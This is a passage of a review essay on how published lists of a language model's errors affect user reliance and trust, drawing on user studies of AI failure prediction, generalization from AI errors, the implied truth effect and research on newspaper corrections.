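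Poor descriptions are another possible cause. Some were clear, such as the one for questions about psychology and neuroscience, but another, "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", gives a user almost no information. A screenshot in Mozannar and colleagues' paper shows this entry applied to a question about which trait a child is likely to inherit from his father. The model correctly picks a gap between the teeth over options like a favourite colour, but the screen shows a recommendation to ignore the answer.

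### Whether there are failure patterns to find

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why teaching people about the language model's errors had failed. It divides the approach into four stages: researchers sort a model's answers into right and wrong ones, use software to find and describe patterns among the wrong ones, turn those descriptions into guidelines and teach them, and measure whether the teaching worked. A problem at any stage could explain the failure.

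The model's errors might have been too scattered for a short list to describe. To check this, Stringham and colleagues define two measures of clustering, coverage and error ratio. Let *G* be a group of questions with something in common, *W* the set of questions the model gets wrong, and *C* the set it gets right. Vertical bars denote the number of questions in a set, and ∩ means the questions that two sets share.

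*coverage(G)* = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*W*|

*error ratio(G)* = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*G* ∩ *C*|

(The sentence that introduces the symbols in Stringham and colleagues' paper swaps the labels for right and wrong answers. Their formulas and results use the labels the right way round, as here.)

A useful entry needs both high coverage and a high error ratio. "Complex problem solving" might cover most of a model's errors, but it would also include many questions the model gets right. A description of one strange question that the model always gets wrong has a high error ratio but almost no coverage. Stringham and colleagues count a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three such questions wrong. They add that the threshold should depend on the stakes. In medical diagnosis, users might want to know about patterns with a ratio of 0.33, or one error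 in four questions.

They applied this test to the mathematics and health questions in MMLU and to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems. MMLU already labels each question by subject, and MathCAMPS sorts its problems by 49 skills, such as solving linear equations in one variable, so the researchers could check which labels had high error ratios. They found such labels for every model they examined, so a lack of patterns can't be the whole explanation.

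The number of patterns varied a lot between models. On the school problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2%. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, Opus had four, and Sonnet and Haiku had seven each.

The two descriptions in each of Cabrera and colleagues' tasks covered seven of the AI's eight errors (88%), with an error ratio of 7 to 3. A user who knew GPT-4o's one pattern and avoided every question of that type would still encounter 89% of its errors. If stronger models generally have more scattered errors, a short list will become less useful as models improve, even if every entry is accurate. Results from two models on one set of problems are not enough to establish that stronger models' errors are generally more scattered.

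High coverage isn't always useful either. All five of the maths subjects in MMLU passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, so together they covered all of its maths errors. But a list of those subjects amounts to "don't trust this model with maths", and it can't help a user work out which maths questions the model is more likely to get wrong.

The analysis also leaves out one school-maths skill on which accuracy was 0%, to keep an extreme value from distorting the results. The error ratio has no finite value for that skill because its formula divides by the number of right answers. Using the error rate instead would avoid this problem, since it would be 100%. A type of question that a model always gets wrong is about the best entry a list could have, so the coverage figures may understate what a list could achieve.

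### How well software finds the patterns

At the second stage, Stringham and colleagues tested four automatic methods. The simplest gives GPT-4o all the questions a model got wrong and has it describe what they have in common. D5 compares the wrong answers with the right ones. The other two, IntegrAI and one based on "mapper graphs", group similar questions by their embeddings and then have a language model describe the groups.

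The researchers knew the true patterns from the labels, so they could score the methods. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how closely each generated description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Each known pattern got the score of its best match. A person who rated some of the same descriptions mostly agreed with o3-mini. The researchers judged that descriptions scoring 4 were generally detailed enough to use, while those scoring 3 often lacked something important and could mislead.

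| Model and questions | Known patterns | Errors covered | Score of simple prompt | Score of IntegrAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths | 5 | 100% | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school maths | 5 | 37.6% | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 11.2% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The simple prompt came closest overall, and IntegrAI never scored above 3.25 for any model. In a typical example, the simple prompt's description of abstract algebra mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups and scored 4, while IntegrAI's mentioned complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning and scored 3. For GPT-4o, having fewer patterns to find didn't make the task easier. Giving the methods the model's written reasoning as well as the questions helped in some cases and hurt in others.

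Stringham and colleagues conclude that poor descriptions may explain why onboarding failed on MMLU. Their scores, if anything, overstate how well the methods work, because they reward each known pattern a method recovers but don't penalize false ones. A list with five good entries and five false ones could get full marks, even though users couldn't tell which five to believe. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet score a whole list automatically.

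### Teaching people to predict failures

Stringham and colleagues kept the third stage, teaching, largely as Mozannar and colleagues had designed it. They changed the fourth stage, measurement, to test whether people could anticipate when the AI would be wrong, rather than count how many questions people answered correctly with its help.

For each of 20 MMLU questions, twenty people recorded whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and judged the same questions again. The questions and descriptions came mostly from the earlier study.

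After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the AI's failures better than before. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect by the usual convention. The p-value was 0.0009, so a result like this would be very unlikely if nothing had changed between the two rounds. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a rough 95% confidence interval for d runs from 0.4 to 1.4.

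The average hides large differences between subjects. These are the shares of correct predictions for some of them:

| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
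| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Predictions improved most on global facts, which includes things like military spending and rates of mental illness. People probably expected a language model to know such figures, and one of the descriptions would have corrected them. The descriptions named almost every subject where predictions improved. This suggests that an entry is most valuable when it contradicts what users would otherwise assume and when they can easily tell that it applies.

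The descriptions covered none of the four subjects where predictions got worse. Stringham and colleagues think that participants matched these questions to entries that didn't really apply. The lesson had taught them that the AI does well on sociology, and they seem to have treated moral scenarios as a kind of sociology. They predicted that the AI would fail on 16 of the moral-scenario questions before the lesson and on 3 afterwards. For machine learning and statistics, they seem to have applied an entry about the AI's weakness in maths, and so they expected failures on questions that it could answer.

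Users failed to recognize when an entry applied, which they don't have to do when the relevant entries are displayed for them. Their mistakes also show that a list can do harm even when all its entries are true. The mistake about moral scenarios is probably the worse of the two, because it would lead people to accept wrong answers they would previously have doubted. Entries about what an AI does well may need clearer boundaries than entries about what it does badly.

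The study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice and practised in between, so we don't know how much they would have improved without the descriptions. In the traffic-light experiment, the group that practised with feedback but saw no descriptions scored 3.2 points higher than people without onboarding, which is more than half of the full onboarding's gain.

The scoring may account for some of the improvement too. Stringham and colleagues included five questions that matched none of the descriptions and gave participants credit for recognising this. Participants' score on these questions rose from 0.00 to 0.63, but they hadn't seen the descriptions before the lesson, so they couldn't have known that none applied. If all five questions were among each person's 20 and counted towards the total, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points. Participants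 with graduate training in computer science improved by 11 points overall, and the rest by 20.

The participants were also unusual. Stringham and colleagues first tried the study on six people from an online recruitment site, but were confident that only two had understood the task. They then recruited from their own network, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. People who know the researchers may try harder than ordinary users and may guess what result the researchers hope for. But participants without a computing background gained more, so the general public could benefit more if they could be persuaded to pay attention.

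### Predicting failures and making better decisions

Stringham and colleagues prefer their measure because team accuracy, the share of questions that a person and an AI get right together, can hide what people have learned. Someone may correctly judge that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it herself. She then follows the AI anyway or makes her own mistake, so her score is no better than if she had learned nothing. This objection applies to some extent to the MMLU experiment, where people working alone got barely half of the questions right.

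But the new measure has the reverse problem. The study asked people whether they would use the AI and treated their answers as predictions of whether it would be right. These are different questions whenever the person is worse at the task than the AI. A participant who would get 40% right in a subject where the AI gets 45% would do better using the AI. Yet she scores higher if she says she would not use it, because that counts as predicting that the AI will be wrong, which is true 55% of the time.

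People may also fail to act on a correct prediction. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of 77 people who worked with a language model into which researchers had inserted plausible false information. One sign of heavy overreliance was hesitating over a false claim and then accepting it. Stringham and colleagues' participants only had to say whether they would use the AI. Participants in the earlier MMLU experiment faced a harder test of what they had learned, because they saw a fluent answer and an explanation.

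The two experiments also don't show that the choice of measure alone decides whether teaching works. Stringham and colleagues didn't measure team accuracy among their own 20 participants, who differed from the earlier ones in background and probably in motivation. Their suggestion that poor descriptions caused the earlier failure is also hard to reconcile with their results, because they taught the same descriptions and found a large effect. The descriptions may have been good enough to improve predictions in the subjects they named, but too vague to prevent mistakes in other subjects.

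Neither measure accounts for checking the answer elsewhere, which people can often do outside an experiment. If the participant in the example could raise her accuracy from 40% to 80% by consulting a textbook, knowing that the AI is right only 45% of the time would be very valuable to her. An MMLU experiment without a textbook would show no benefit from that knowledge. Stringham and colleagues treat it as an open problem that some users know they shouldn't rely on an AI but can't do the task themselves. For many users, a reliable place to check would solve this problem.

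Both attempts to teach people about a language model used GPT-3.5-turbo's answers from 2023, and a 2026 model may not be weak in the same subjects. Users also have trouble matching a new question to a written description, which depends less on the model. This problem probably gets worse if a stronger model's failures are narrower, because the descriptions have to be more specific and users will meet a matching case less often.

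## From listed errors to unlisted ones

An accurate list can still omit most of a model's errors, as a list of GPT-4o's one failure pattern on school maths would. Unlisted errors are errors of a kind that the list doesn't mention. What readers conclude about unlisted errors may matter more than anything they learn from the list.

Suppose the error list for a health chatbot has a single entry, which warns that the chatbot is often wrong about doses of children's medicines. One reader may start to doubt everything the chatbot writes, including its advice on jogging. Another may doubt it only on similar questions, such as doses for adults. A third may notice that the list doesn't mention adult doses and conclude that the chatbot gets them right. Readers can't tell from the entry alone whether to trust the chatbot on adult doses.

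Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which people saw an AI get one thing right or wrong and then predicted how it would do on another. The participants had no error list, but they had to make the same kind of inference as someone reading one.

### Doubting similar questions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the *human generalization function*. They write it as *b(x | x′, f)*, the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered question *x′*. If seeing that answer doesn't change the probability, the person hasn't generalized from *x′* to *x*.

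The study measured this by asking people online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems meant to be difficult for language models.

In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most pairs didn't change anyone's estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the main survey. They collected 18,972 judgements in all.

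The pilot result counts against the idea that one error makes people suspicious of everything. People reacted more to errors than to successes, though. For random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that an estimate would change after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. Its predictions also depended on subject matter. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect people's estimates for a question about metabolism, and that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect those for arithmetic.

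A model's errors often don't follow the similarities that people see between questions, which makes it less sensible to doubt a question because it resembles a listed error. Vafa and colleagues found that Llama-2, a model from 2023, solved a puzzle about who ended up in which position on a football team but failed a nearly identical one. People who saw it solve the first became more confident that it would solve the second.

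They illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. The second model is better, but suppose a user correctly learns that the first can do only arithmetic, and concludes from a few good answers that the second can do all of maths. If she then gives the second model equal numbers of questions from the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the first model will make no mistakes because she gives it only arithmetic.

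An error list could correct this user by warning her about single-variable calculus. But she might then assume that the model also fails at multivariable calculus, which is harder, and stop using it for something it does perfectly. To prevent this, the entry would also have to say that the model does multivariable calculus well.

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether this problem gets worse with stronger models. They scored eight models from 2023 by how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For a single question, the score is

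*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the probability a person gives to the model being right, *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. A user for whom mistakes are costly has a high *α* and uses the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). An *α* of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and an *α* of 99 gives 99%. Dividing by the highest possible score puts every model on a scale from 0 to 1.

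GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, with a 50% threshold. With a 99% threshold, it had the worst, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, stronger models can do worse on the questions people choose for them, because people overestimate what the models can do.

This result is better evidence that people are bad at anticipating any model's errors than that they would be safer with a weak model. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so it is roughly people's average doubt about those questions. A score of 0.379 means that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and 0.392 means about 61% for Alpaca. The difference is about one percentage point and comes from BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The scoring also gives GPT-4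 little credit for making fewer mistakes.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

People also seem to consider how difficult the questions are when they generalize from one answer to another. A teacher will worry more about a pupil who gets 7 × 8 wrong than about one who fails at calculus. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people judge AI the same way, using their own sense of what is difficult.

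The reasoning works well for pupils. Suppose the teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. She expects a strong pupil to solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak pupil to solve 80% and 30%. If the pupil fails a hard problem, the chance that he is strong drops from 50% to 36%. If he fails an easy one, it drops to 20%. Her estimate of his chance on the next hard problem falls from 45% to 41% after he fails a hard problem, and to 36% after he fails an easy one.

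For an AI, the same reasoning goes wrong if the problems that are easy for people aren't the ones that are easy for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the mistake as

*perceived difficulty* = *λ* × *difficulty for people* + (1 − *λ*) × *difficulty for the AI*

where *λ* runs from 0, for someone who ignores human difficulty, to 1, for someone who considers nothing else.

In one study, the August 2023 version of ChatGPT correctly answered 82% of 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests. It did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its performance gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

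Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one other problem. Failing an easy problem lowered their expectations more than failing a hard one. The published estimates imply a difference of about 5 percentage points between a typical easy failure and a typical hard one. Readers of an error list may make the same mistake. An entry about simple sums could put them off asking for calculus that the model does well, and an entry about an advanced subject may leave them too confident about basic questions.

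The two researchers also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They showed parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Some answers were mistakes a person might make, and others were strange. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is a strange one. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless.

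The strange answers lowered people's belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use Dewey. Dewey was highly accurate overall, but participants judged it from a handful of its worst answers. A list that illustrates its entries with the strangest examples might have the same effect, unless it also states how rare they are.

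A more recent experiment found less evidence of this. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool got one, three or five of the ten wrong. The errors were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

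Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents whenever it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The location of the errors made little difference, with bids averaging $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones. A gap of that size could easily be chance, but the uncertainty around it is only a few cents, which rules out a large effect.

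These results conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's less than they seem to. In a questionnaire, errors on simple diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI more than errors on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that difficulty may affect people's beliefs without affecting what they will pay. But people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, though the researchers found this only by exploring the data afterwards.

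The main comparison also can't show whether participants learned where the tool fails, which is what matters for an error list. It averages each person's bids over eight new diagrams, some simple and some complex. Someone who had noticed that the tool fails on simple diagrams could bid little for those and more for the rest, and still have the same average as someone who had noticed nothing.

### Doubting everything

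Vafa and colleagues' participants saw one answer at a time, and people may extend their doubts further when they see more evidence. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then learned the real scores. The researchers had matched the AI systems with the people so that both did about equally well on each topic.

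The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as the result of ability minus difficulty. Kelly and colleagues compared a version that gives the AI one general ability with a version that gives it a separate ability for each topic. The version with separate abilities fitted people's estimates better, so participants noticed that the AI had strengths and weaknesses. But they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, even though the real correlations were about equal for the AI and for people.

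This made them slow to learn what the AI was bad at. Participants with a low-scoring AI lowered their estimates on all four topics after the first round of feedback, even on maths and video games, where their estimates were already too low. Even after 16 sets, people's estimates for different topics remained too close to the AI's overall average, so they were too high for its worst topics and too low for its best.

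An error by one AI can also make people doubt another. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on failures in public services. In one, people read a news article about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would get the calculations wrong.

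On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. In another study, participants agreed more strongly that algorithms doing such work resemble one another (5.60) than that people doing it do (4.46), and this statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected failures. Knowing more about AI didn't reduce the effect, but telling participants that the algorithms had little in common eliminated it.

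In the comparisons between Arkansas and Kentucky, or other pairs of places, people expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person. Because everyone had read about a failure, the comparisons don't show how much the news itself raised that expectation. The participants also gave ratings instead of deciding whether to follow a particular answer. Still, the finding about differences suggests that if doubts spread because people assume algorithms are all alike, a publisher may be able to contain them by saying which systems an entry doesn't apply to. The same approach might work for tasks within one system, although the study didn't test that.

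Researchers who study automated equipment make a similar distinction between *component-specific trust* (judging each part of a system separately) and *system-wide trust* (treating the parts as one). *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009) found that people who had a perfectly reliable aid and an unreliable one tended to treat the two as a unit. To give an idea of the task, a related experiment by Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges while keeping a simulated drone on course. Each gauge had its own automated aid with its own level of reliability.

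People steering a drone may be too busy to keep track of which aid is which. A user reading an AI's answers at her desk has more time to separate its strengths from its weaknesses. But a chatbot answers questions about history and medicine in the same window and tone, so she has no visible boundary like the one between two gauges. Even for cars, where the subsystems have different names and functions, *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) describes it as unresolved whether drivers who lose trust in one subsystem also lose trust in the others.

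An entry in an error list is more like Kelly and colleagues' feedback than like the single answers that Vafa and colleagues showed. An entry such as "Wrong on 60% of tax questions" summarises many answers, so it can reasonably affect a reader's view of the model more than one mistake would. Some of that effect will probably extend to how the reader judges the model on other subjects.

### Reading silence as a clean bill

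When doubts spread from listed errors to unlisted answers, people rely too little on those answers. But they may also rely on them too much, by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is right. The best-known evidence comes from research on fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people news headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings made those headlines slightly less believable, but they also made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings.

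This inference can be rational. Suppose half of all headlines are false, and fact-checkers put a warning on 40% of the false ones and none of the true ones. Out of 100 headlines, 20 carry a warning, and 50 of the remaining 80 are true. A reader who sees no warning on a headline should raise her estimate of the chance that it is true from 50% to 62.5%. Her estimate will be too high if she assumes that the fact-checkers have checked every headline.

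The same calculation shows how much reassurance a reader should take from an AI's error list. If *e* is the model's overall error rate, *c* the list's coverage, and *s* the share of all answers that fall under its entries, then

*error rate on unlisted answers* = *e* × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*)

In the earlier example of 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, the list covered 60% of the errors, and the error rate on unlisted answers was 10%. If the list had covered only 11% of the errors and applied to 5% of the answers, that rate would have been nearly 19%, and a reader would have had hardly any reason to trust the unlisted answers more than before. But readers can't tell which kind of list they have unless the publisher states what share of the errors it covers.

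How much the finding about headlines applies to AI depends partly on where the warnings appear. A description shown beside some of an AI's answers works much like a warning on a headline, because the user can immediately see which answers lack one. This may be why participants in Cabrera and colleagues' study seemed to follow the AI more on ordinary cases. A document on a developer's website is less likely to have this effect, since people who never open it can't notice what it leaves out.

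Another reason to expect a weaker effect with AI, wherever the entries appear, is that an AI's answers all come from the same system. Headlines come from many publishers, so a warning on one is little evidence about another. An entry about an AI's error may make the unlisted answers look safe by comparison, but it is also a reason to doubt the system that produced them. Depending on the reader, either effect could be stronger, or the two could cancel out. Participants in Stringham and colleagues' study had misplaced confidence about moral scenarios, but this doesn't show which effect is stronger, because they probably misapplied an entry rather than noticed a gap in the list.

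Pennycook and colleagues also found a remedy. In a second experiment, they marked some of the true headlines as verified, so that unmarked headlines looked unchecked. The unmarked false headlines no longer gained credibility. A developer could similarly publish the areas where it tested a model and found few errors, alongside the failures. Readers could then tell which areas had passed tests and which had not been tested.

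### What people learn and forget with use

People who use a system for weeks can compare the list with their own experience. Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied this with 51 people in a driving simulator, in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down when the car ahead gets too close. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

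One group read a correct description of the system and its limits, a second read a description that left out the problems, and a third read about additional problems that never occurred in the simulator. Everyone then drove the same stretch of motorway with the same system three times over six weeks.

All three groups ended up with a similar and fairly accurate picture of what the system could do, but their trust developed differently. It rose steadily among drivers with the correct description and rose from a lower starting point among those with the overlong one. Drivers who hadn't read about the problems lost trust as they encountered them and didn't regain it. Knowing about a failure in advance seems to make it less damaging to trust, but this result doesn't tell us whether people took over at the right moment.

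The drivers with the overlong list gradually forgot the problems that never happened, but drivers can forget true entries in the same way. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 new users on real roads over ten drives. These drivers tended to forget real limits that they never encountered, so the researchers recommend reminding drivers of them from time to time.

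AI users are likely to have the same problem with rare failures. If a failure affects one answer in 500, someone who asks five questions a day will encounter it about once every 100 days. By then she may well have forgotten the list's entry on it, which is often her only protection if the failure is dangerous.

AI users may also learn less from experience than drivers do. A driver notices when her car fails to slow down, but an AI's wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, so a user may encounter an unlisted failure many times without learning that it exists. Her trust then won't fall as it did for the drivers with the incomplete description, and she will keep accepting the errors.

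Even immediate feedback doesn't always solve the problem. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a human, and learned after each one whether the one they chose had got it right. The problems had colour labels. People were right 78% of the time on blue problems and 23% of the time on green ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. At the end, participants chose who should handle each colour from then on.

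The best choice was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 55% of participants made this choice and 34% gave both colours to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" with no human features, 73% made the best choice and 15% gave both colours to the AI. Although the colour showed which category each problem belonged to, many participants still seem to have reasoned that an AI that beats people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones.

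Some of the tasks people give an AI have no right answer to check its output against. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. People expected it to choose much as they had. Those with more experience of generative AI predicted no better than the rest, although the study didn't follow anyone as they gained experience. A user who leaves such a decision to an AI may never find out that it chose differently than she would have, so if a list of errors omits the difference, she is left assuming that the AI chooses much as she would.

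## Journalism: what published corrections do to belief and trust

Newspapers began publishing accounts of their own errors long before AI companies did. Editors publish corrections to stop readers believing something false, and many also hope that corrections will make readers trust the paper more. The Washington Post's corrections policy, which the journalism scholar Scott Maier quotes in the magazine Nieman Reports, states that "Confessing error enhances our credibility with readers". In experiments, corrections change beliefs a great deal but tend to lower trust slightly.

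A correction shows readers exactly which claim to stop believing, but it gives them much less information about which of the newspaper's other stories to doubt.

### A retracted story in a simulated Twitter feed

*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) used a real news story to measure how corrections affect both belief and trust. A man claimed that he had left Toronto and become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) and the New York Times both reported on his claims, then retracted that reporting after doubts arose about his credibility. The experiment used the CBC because Americans know it less well than the Times and disagree about it less.

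The researchers recruited 2,862 Americans online and showed them a mock Twitter feed containing the CBC's report and four neutral tweets. Participants rated the accuracy of the claim that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner, and how much they trusted the CBC to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. They then saw one of five randomly assigned versions of a second feed and answered the same questions again. Both questions used four-point scales. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from those of people whose second feed contained only neutral tweets.

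| Second feed | Belief accuracy | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction by the CBC | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Doubts from a third party | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, CBC first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, third party first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Of the people who saw only neutral tweets, 63.3% thought the claim was somewhat or very accurate. This fell to 53.2% among those who saw the third party's doubts and to 19.0% among those who saw the retraction. The retraction made beliefs more accurate by 0.91 standard deviations and lowered trust by only 0.12. Hardly anyone could have known about the retraction beforehand. In a separate survey of 253 people from the same recruitment pool, only six could name the Times as having recently retracted a story and say what it was about.

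The third party had much less influence than the CBC, but their messages also differed in content. The CBC's tweet admitted that its reporting had fallen short of its standards, while the third party only asked why anyone had published such an unreliable source. Freitag and colleagues had the third party ask a question because outsiders can rarely prove that a story is false and often just ask questions. Readers may also be wary of people who point out other people's mistakes. Two studies described in Nieman Lab's *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (2024) found that people generally trust journalists who confirm a claim but trust those who correct a false one less.

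Adding the third party's doubts made the retraction less effective. Freitag and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the second message diluted the first or confused readers. If so, a publisher should admit an error plainly, because readers who see an admission next to a vaguer criticism may think the matter is unresolved.

The effect on beliefs is probably smaller in everyday life, because many people who read a false story never see the correction, whereas every participant saw both the false report and the retraction in the same session. The American Press Institute urges newsrooms to help corrections spread the way the original mistake may have. The experiment also used a single story that few Americans cared about, and didn't test whether either effect lasted. Beliefs improved less among Republicans than among Democrats and independents, and a story about American politics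 might have widened that gap.

### Why a small loss of trust can be reasonable

A loss of 0.11 points is equivalent to one reader in nine moving down one step on the scale while the rest stay where they were. This can be a sensible response to new information, though publishers may also see it as a punishment for honesty. Participants were asked whether the CBC would report the news accurately, and they had just learned of a story that it got wrong.

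Suppose a reader thinks a news outlet is equally likely to be careful, with serious errors in 1% of its stories, or careless, with serious errors in 5%. She therefore expects 3% of its stories to be wrong. She then learns that a story she happened to read was wrong. A careless outlet's stories are five times as likely to be wrong as a careful one's, so the chance that this outlet is careless rises from 50% to 83%. But the share of its stories she expects to be wrong rises only from 3% to 4.3%. She should trust the next story a little less, but this one error is a poor reason to stop reading the outlet.

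The people who saw no correction trusted the CBC more partly because they didn't know about the error, so their trust was no better founded than that of the people who saw the retraction. We can't tell whether either group trusted the CBC the right amount, because the experiment didn't measure how often its stories are wrong.

It also didn't test whether the retraction helped people judge other CBC stories. The most useful lesson from this error was probably about stories that depend on one man's account of himself. But a reader who learned that lesson could give the same answer on a four-point scale as a reader who trusted every CBC story a little less.

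### What readers say they want

People say they value news organisations that admit mistakes. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which the public viewed errors somewhat more favourably if the outlet had corrected them. One of these, a Swedish study by Karlsson, Clerwall and Nord (2017), found that open corrections could strengthen the trust of people who already trusted the media a lot, according to a press release on the science news service idw. The differences were small, though, and corrections didn't make up for bad journalism.

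An earlier experiment by the same three Swedish researchers was less encouraging for publishers. In 2014, they tested news that included a correction of a minor error about the cost of a water park. According to Freitag and colleagues, participants trusted the news no more with the correction than without it. That error was much less serious than an invented executioner, so the result doesn't tell us much about serious errors, but it does suggest that a routine correction does little to increase trust.

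The Swedish survey and the American experiment seem to conflict about people with high trust in the media, whose trust in the CBC fell the most after a correction in the experiment. Participants in the two studies were probably comparing different things. Someone asked about corrections in a survey is likely to imagine a mistake she already knows about, so the alternative is a paper that won't admit it. In the experiment, the alternative was never hearing about the mistake. A reader can prefer a paper that admits a mistake to one that doesn't, and still trust it less than she did before she learned of the mistake.

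Freitag and colleagues didn't cleanly test whether an outlet keeps more trust by admitting an error or by refusing to. People who saw both the third party's doubts and the CBC's retraction trusted the CBC less than people who saw only the doubts. But only the retraction confirmed that the story was unreliable, so the lower trust could be a response to the confirmed error, the admission, or both. To separate the two, an experiment would have to prove the error to everyone and vary only whether the outlet admitted it.

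### Explanations and reputations

Explaining why corrections are valuable may prevent some of the lost trust. In *Explain Yourself*, de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn (2026) randomly assigned 178 people to read science and technology news with a correction, an explanation of why such corrections are valuable, both, or neither. Corrections reduced readers' trust in the author's expertise. Explanations increased trust in the article and the author, and offset some of the harm that corrections did to trust in journalism.

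With only about 89 people on each side of its main comparisons, this study could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, over three times the loss of trust in the CBC experiment. The test of whether explanations offset the harm from corrections was even less precise, because it compared all four groups of about 45. The finding is plausible but needs a larger test. It is consistent with research on reports of scientific failures. According to *How news coverage affects public trust in science* (2021), such stories can damage trust in science when they leave out that science corrects itself.

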